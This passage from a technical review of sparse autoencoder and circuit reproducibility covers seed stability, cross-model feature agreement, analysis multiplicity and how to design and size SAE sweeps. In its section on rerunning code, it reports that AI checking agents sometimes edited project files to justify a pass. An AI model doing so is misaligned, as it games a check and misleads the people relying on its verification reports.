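Pooling latents from several runs is the most direct remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from several SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They then used the 16,384 directions with the highest reappearance rates as the starting point for a new SAE, which they trained for about 2 million more tokens. Pools from as few as four runs already favoured latents with high rates. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its benchmark scores were similar:

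| Score | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Autointerp | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR, 20 latents zeroed | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| TPP, 20 latents zeroed | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Only the autointerp difference is clearly larger than scoring noise, judging by the thresholds Chanin found for another SAE. Pooling requires several training runs instead of one. The extra training moved some latents towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction. Pooling mostly leaves out the unstable part of the dictionary, so it does not show which features are in that part.

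Jedryszek and Crook tested weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which needs no extra runs but leaves a much smaller dictionary. They suspect that most of the gain in agreement comes from the smaller size, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. That comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE because they had no valid description. All 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. If steering with those 115 had always failed, the regularised SAE's success rate would have been 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. The benefit could therefore be small for someone who picks a live latent at random.

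Archetypal SAEs restrict where the directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, make each direction a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so they first group the activations and use 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from these averages:

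D = WC + Λ

Here each row of D is one latent's direction, C contains the centres, W contains the weights, and Λ contains the small deviations. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average matched similarity between runs was 0.927 for this design and 0.542 for TopK. The two designs reconstructed almost equally well.

Part of this gain may come from directions that resemble one another. The relaxed dictionary's stable rank, a measure of how evenly its directions spread out, was 5.9, versus 141.6 for TopK. A single axis therefore accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, versus 0.7% for TopK. Even poorly matched directions can then have fairly high similarity. Another reason for caution is that Brzozowski and Chung found that a shared starting point can produce much of the stability. On text, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct competitively.

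Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and latent values under three conditions: both reconstruct almost every activation well, directions that are active together are close to perpendicular, and the data contains varied enough combinations of latents. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the dictionary can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

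Their design changes TopK in three steps. It lets latents take negative values, adds a penalty that keeps jointly active directions nearly perpendicular, and replaces the encoder's single calculation with five repeated ones. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions. For Pythia-160M, it also gives the overlap in active latents, which is the number active on a token in both runs divided by the number active in either run.

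| Design | Similarity, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia | Active-latent overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 39.8% | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 0.873 | 63.1% | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.858 | 52.6% | 0.179 |
| With the new encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.797 | 37.5% | 0.148 |

The full design is almost perfectly stable on the simplest artificial data. On Pythia, it reconstructs best but is slightly less stable than plain TopK. The most stable version on Pythia only adds negative values, so the gain in stability does not come from the penalty that the theorem suggests. Nelson and colleagues think the full design's remaining problem is that training may not find the best solution.

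In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) tried to give guarantees for individual features by deriving limits on how much a dictionary can change before a recovered feature might stop counting as recovered. In small dictionaries trained on artificial data, the differences between seeds were too large for these limits to meaningfully certify any feature. Over three seeds, 55% of the features switched between recovered and not recovered at the standard threshold, even though the average similarity moved by at most 0.0054.

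### Agreement between different language models

Researchers also study universality, the hypothesis that different language models learn the same features. Testing it requires another way to match latents. A direction has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models that share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

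They compared the geometry of the two dictionaries on these pairs using two scores. The first measures how well linear transformations can line up the two sets of directions, and the second measures whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the first score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and the second was 0.195, against 0.0004. The selected latents therefore have related arrangements in the two models, though the distances agree only weakly. These scores provide little information about the roughly 80% of pairs that the filters removed.

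More recent methods train one dictionary for several models, which avoids matching features afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and a k of 32, trained on activations from four models mapped into a shared space. On matched inputs, the overlap in active latents between any two models was about 0.6, so roughly 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was equally high for a fifth model whose activations were not used to train the SAE.

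In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models its own encoder and decoder but a shared set of latents, so that latent 500, for example, stood for the same thing in every model. The models were versions of Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma with about a billion parameters each and different tokenizers. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When each model's encoder independently selected 128 latents for a token, about 59 were common to all four models.

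Some of this agreement is built in, because training rewards latents that can reconstruct one model's activations from another's. Whether descriptions carry over is a better test, because training did not reward that directly. Only 17.2% of latents had a description that clearly fitted in at least one model, but those descriptions scored 0.850 for clarity on average across all four. The latents' effects agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models on the output score, Arad and colleagues' measure of how strongly a latent promotes particular tokens. A shared latent can therefore respond to similar text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

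Agreement between models does not imply agreement between seeds. In the plane example, a shared dictionary could give four models run A's directions with one seed and run B's with another. The models would agree with each other equally well in both cases. Ognev and colleagues report that three seeds of their dictionary differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, which shows that the seeds reconstruct equally well but not that they find the same latents.

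Even a latent that reappears in all 96 runs on GPT-2 may reflect something peculiar to GPT-2 or its training data. When researchers compare separately trained SAEs from two models, they also need to know how many latents match between SAEs trained on one of those models with different seeds, using the same matching rule. If two seeds share only 42% of their latents, an overlap of 38% between models would mean that changing the model had lowered the overlap by only 4 percentage points.

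## How reproducible are conclusions from sweeps, and how should a sweep be designed?

Rerunning the same code on the same SAE can give nearly the same scores, but a conclusion based on those scores may not hold with new training seeds, different analysis choices or a different language model. Someone designing a sweep should therefore decide in advance which of these changes the conclusion needs to hold under, and plan enough runs to check.

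### Rerunning the same code

Chanin rescored one Gemma Scope SAE five times and compared his average on nine scores with the values Karvonen and colleagues had published. Eight were within 0.012 of the published values. The ninth, SCR with 500 latents zeroed, was 0.042 lower. That score has a standard deviation of 0.037 between rescorings. If the published value is a single score, the difference between it and a five-score average has a standard deviation of 0.037 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.041, so this difference is about what scoring noise would produce.

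A software update also made every RAVEL run crash until Chanin patched the code. SAEBench's RAVEL code works only if each layer of Gemma returns its output inside a container called a tuple, but version 5.6.2 of transformers, the library that runs the model, returns the output directly. An update that changed the scores without causing an error would be much harder to notice than a crash, so library versions are worth recording along with the results.

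Other interpretability projects can be harder to rerun. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had AI agents check 30 projects by reading the reports, running the code and trying to replicate the results. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. One project's code calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full data set. Another project was missing the code for two of its reported experiments.

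The 90% figure is a poor guide to published research. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, a project failed a check if any of three automated evaluations failed it, and the checks covered minor faults such as redundant code. Three of the study's authors reviewed the projects with the same checklist and found 87 failures. The checking agents caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. In one of the 20 failures they missed, a neuron's effect had been measured only on a translation task, but the report used it to support a more general claim. In early tests, the checking agents also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Automated checks therefore look most useful for finding missing files and broken code, while a person still has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the results.

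### Retraining with new seeds

Rerunning code checks the calculation, but only retraining can show whether a conclusion depends on one set of SAEs. Chanin had three training seeds for each of his four Matryoshka variants, so he could rank the variants separately for each seed and compare the rankings. The average rank correlation between seeds was 1.00 for squared error, 0.67 for autointerp and for sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, 0.20 for RAVEL disentanglement, and −0.20 for SCR with ten latents zeroed. Random rankings would give a negative average about 55% of the time, so the negative value only means that the seeds did not agree.

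Whether a conclusion reproduces also depends on which property of the latents it describes. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on small neural networks that solve physics equations, with three SAE seeds for each network. The directions of matched latents had an average similarity of about 0.27 between seeds, barely above the 0.255 for two random dictionaries. But the typical latent had a counterpart in another run whose activity correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. Some of that agreement could be chance, because each counterpart is the best match among 512 candidates. Even so, a claim about when latents are active could hold after retraining in cases where a claim about their directions would not.

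### Changing the analysis

Two researchers using the same model and tools can reach different conclusions because they make different choices in their analysis. The most thorough tests of this have examined circuits rather than dictionaries. A circuit is a small set of connections, or edges, between a model's components that researchers believe accounts for one behaviour. They usually find one by scoring each edge by its estimated importance and keeping those with the highest scores.

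In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a model under the EU's AI Act. The test case was GPT-2 small completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score edges, how to disable them, how to measure the effect and how many edges to keep. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one scoring method crashed every time and 52% of the remaining combinations produced no circuit under the rule for choosing circuit size, which left 7,561 combinations.

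The median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 4%, defined as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour takes place in early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components. If n_c of the N combinations lead to statement c, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements is

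F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Disagreement was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, from 41% of combinations, was that the behaviour is in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, was that it is in late layers. Fixing the measure of the effect, the most influential single choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time over all sizes, but 27.5% of the time when both circuits had the same number of edges. For random circuits, the rates were 67.7% and 42.3%. The discovered circuits therefore had the higher rate of disagreement over all sizes but the lower rate at equal sizes. L0 reversed the comparison between designs A and B in a similar way in the earlier invented example.

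A third of the circuits had only ten edges and got about half of the examples right, so a careful analyst might have rejected many of them. But these weak circuits cannot explain all of the disagreement, which was slightly higher among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 edges (51% and 57%) than among those with ten (45%). The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so by August 2026.

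Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested fewer choices on three tasks and three models. They repeated the search for a circuit on 100 data sets, each drawn at random from the original with replacement. Circuits from different samples had an average overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14.

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and tried seven configurations of the search method on a Llama model with a billion parameters. In a task about comparing years, six of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of examples, so by that measure they were equally good. Yet five of them had overlaps of only 0.09 to 0.57 with the sixth, the most typical circuit. On a grammar task, overlaps with the most typical circuit were higher, at 0.53 to 0.96, but all seven circuits reproduced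 the model's answers poorly. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

None of these percentages applies to SAE sweeps. Circuit discovery either keeps an edge or drops it, so a tiny change in an edge's score near the cut-off can change the circuit. A typical SAE score is an average over many latents or data sets, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. But researchers can still use the same method, which is to list the reasonable choices, try all of them and report how often the conclusion holds. Mahale considers requiring at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the combinations to agree before accepting a claim. A researcher could apply the same rule to "A beats B", but the share of combinations that agree is not the probability that A is better, because it depends on which choices are on the list.

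This check takes little compute for many choices in SAE research, because the same trained SAEs can be scored in several ways. It is also needed, because scoring choices can affect a latent's autointerp score more than the SAE's architecture does, as van der Ben and colleagues found. On artificial data, Chanin found that SCR's correlation with true quality was 0.79 when its probe was trained at the standard batch size of 16, but only 0.54 at a batch size of 64. On his Matryoshka variants, the sparse probing rankings for k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4, though four variants are too few to support a strong conclusion.

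### Moving to another model

A conclusion can hold for every seed and every reasonable analysis and still apply to only one language model. Matryoshka's lead on SCR, for example, appeared in Gemma but not in Pythia. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers should specify which part of a finding they expect to carry over to other models. For a model component, this could be its function, its position, when it appears in training, its connections to other components, or the geometry of its weights.

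Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens. Using Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size, Trott looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps at every size. Their position was less predictable, and in the smallest model the strongest ones formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Someone who studied a single model could have reported both the timing and the layer with equal confidence, but only the timing would have generalised. This was a fairly easy test, since all the models had the same training data.

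The same distinction applies to sweeps. "A beats B", "A beats B by 0.02" and "A works best at an L0 of 80" are three separate claims, and results from a second model might support only the first. Testing even that claim requires enough seeds on the second model to detect the gap there.

### Registering predictions before the test

Preregistering a study means recording its predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Patil and colleagues did this after developing their methods on six equations. They wrote five predictions, the pass marks and the scoring rules into their code. Before training any networks on the equations reserved for testing, they stored a timestamped record with a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code.

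One of Patil and colleagues' five predictions was that a probe could recover the individual terms of an equation from a network trained to solve it. To pass, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) had to be at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile for 23 comparison networks, which were either untrained or trained on other equations. For the diffusion term in one equation, R² was 0.991, against 0.149 for the comparison networks. As a negative control, they predicted that the overall size of the solution would not pass, because any network of that shape would represent it. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual items passed.

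The test was fairly close to the development work, since two of the three new equations were variants of one they had already studied. Some predictions they made in advance elsewhere in the project failed. They expected that removing a latent matched to a physical concept would make the network's solution violate its equation more than removing a comparable latent would, but the effect was weak for one equation and reversed for another. They report these failures as well as the five out of five result.

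Preregistration stops a researcher from looking through 34 scores and then presenting the one that favours A as the point of the experiment, but it cannot fix a bad score or a badly matched comparison. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome, so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise.

### A worked sweep: does variant A beat variant B?

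In Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, sampling two smaller dictionaries at each training step gave the best sae-probes score at k = 5 on every seed. With four variants and 34 scores, that could be chance, so a follow-up should test it on new runs. Variant A samples two dictionaries at each step, and variant B, which reconstructed best, samples one.

The question to register is whether, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, A scores higher than B on sae-probes at k = 5, averaged over L0s of 100 and 200. Chanin used an L0 of 100, and 200 is the low end of the range that he and Garriga-Alonso estimate is right for this layer. The researcher should also register the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

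| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Settings to vary | Variant (A or B) crossed with L0 (100 or 200) |
| Settings to hold fixed | Width (about 33,000), 300 million training tokens, batch size |
| Tuning | Three learning rates for each of the four combinations, one run each |
| Main runs | 18 pairs of SAEs, nine at each L0, with a new seed for each pair |
| Main score | sae-probes at k = 5, on the final checkpoint |
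| Secondary scores | Explained variance, RAVEL disentanglement |

Variants A and B get the same number of tuning runs, and for each, the researcher chooses the learning rate with the highest main score. Using one run per learning rate makes the choice noisy, but equally so for both variants. The main runs use different seeds from the tuning runs, so a lucky tuning run cannot raise the final result.

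Each pair consists of one A run and one B run with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. If a particular data order raises both scores, the effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The code needs a separate random-number generator for the data because A draws more random numbers per step than B. With a single generator, the two runs would soon train on different batches.

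### How many seeds to train

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs when comparing two training algorithms. A test can go wrong by reporting a gap that does not exist (a false positive) or by missing one that does (a false negative). Its power is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size. For unpaired runs they recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different amounts of seed noise:

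t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations across seeds and n is the number of runs of each method. In one of their examples, a comparison of two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each gave a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms in fact performed equally well.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds and the true gap between A and B is Δ. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the number of runs per variant is roughly

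n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a gap of one seed standard deviation, Δ = σ and n is about 15.7. Estimating σ from the same runs raises n to 17. Chanin reports about three hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) for each SAE of this size and training length, so 34 runs would take about 102 H100-hours.

| True gap, in seed standard deviations | Runs per variant | Total H100-hours |
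|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 384 |
| 1 | 17 | 102 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |

With three runs per variant, the chance of detecting a gap of one standard deviation is about 16%. Such a gap is fairly large compared with seed noise, since a random run of A would beat a random run of B 76% of the time. It may still be too small to matter in practice. If the standard deviation were 0.002, the gap would be 0.2 percentage points of probe accuracy.

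Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If the scores of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten pairs are enough to detect a gap of one standard deviation, which takes 60 H100-hours. If ρ is zero, pairing doesn't help, and the paired test needs 18 pairs, compared with 17 runs per variant for the unpaired test. The plan above uses 18 pairs because ρ is unknown. The main runs then take 108 H100-hours and the 12 tuning runs take another 36. Once the activations are stored, scoring each of the 36 main SAEs on sae-probes takes 5 to 15 minutes, which adds three to nine hours and brings the total to about 150.

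Scoring SAEs can take far more compute than training them. Chanin used about 84 H100-hours to train the 16 SAEs in his two checkpoint experiments and 500 to 650 to run six evaluations on their checkpoints. Scoring only the final checkpoint on a few chosen tests leaves more compute for seeds.

Researchers should fix the number of runs before the sweep starts. If they keep adding seeds until the p-value drops below 0.05, the false-positive rate will be well above 5%. With 18 pairs and no benefit from pairing, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7σ either side of the measured gap, so even if the estimate were zero, the true gap could still be nearly 0.7σ in either direction.

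### More seeds or more settings?

The researcher could also train all 18 pairs at a single L0. In both designs, if pairing gives no benefit, the standard error of the average gap is the same:

- 18 pairs at one L0: σ × √(2/18) ≈ 0.33σ
- nine pairs at each of two L0s: σ × √(2/9) ≈ 0.47σ at each L0, and 0.47σ/√2 ≈ 0.33σ for the average

Adding the second L0 therefore has almost no downside if the question is about the average gap, and it guards against a conclusion that holds only at an L0 of 100. Finding out whether the gap changes with L0 is much harder, because the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 0.47σ × √2 ≈ 0.67σ, twice that of the average gap. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many runs.

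At the other extreme, the researcher could train one pair at each of 18 L0s. This would show the broad shape of the relationship, but an unusually large gap at one L0 could just be seed noise. SAEBench is this kind of sweep, apparently with one run for each of its 252 combinations. Such a sweep works well for large effects and trends that recur across many settings, and for finding candidates for a narrower sweep with more seeds. To support a claim that extends beyond Gemma, the researcher would need to repeat the narrower sweep on another language model, which would roughly double the compute.

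### What to publish

Other researchers can check the result, or analyse it differently, if they have:

- **The registered plan**, with its date and any later changes. Mahale kept a dated log that also recorded whether each change was made before or after seeing the result it affected.
- **Every run, including tuning runs and failures.** If A fails to train on four of 18 seeds and the researcher drops those runs, A's average describes only its successes. Failures can also be uneven. In Mahale's study, the rule for choosing a circuit's size discarded 0.3% of combinations under one measure of the effect and 78% under another, so the surviving results over-represent the first.
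- **All the seeds**, listed separately for initial weights, data order and scoring.
- **The selection rule** for learning rates and checkpoints, and the number of attempts each variant had.
- **The raw score of every run**, without heavy rounding. Averages and variance shares are not enough for a paired comparison.
- **The code, library versions and trained SAEs.** Chanin released his code and his trained SAEs, so anyone can apply a new score to them without paying for the training again.
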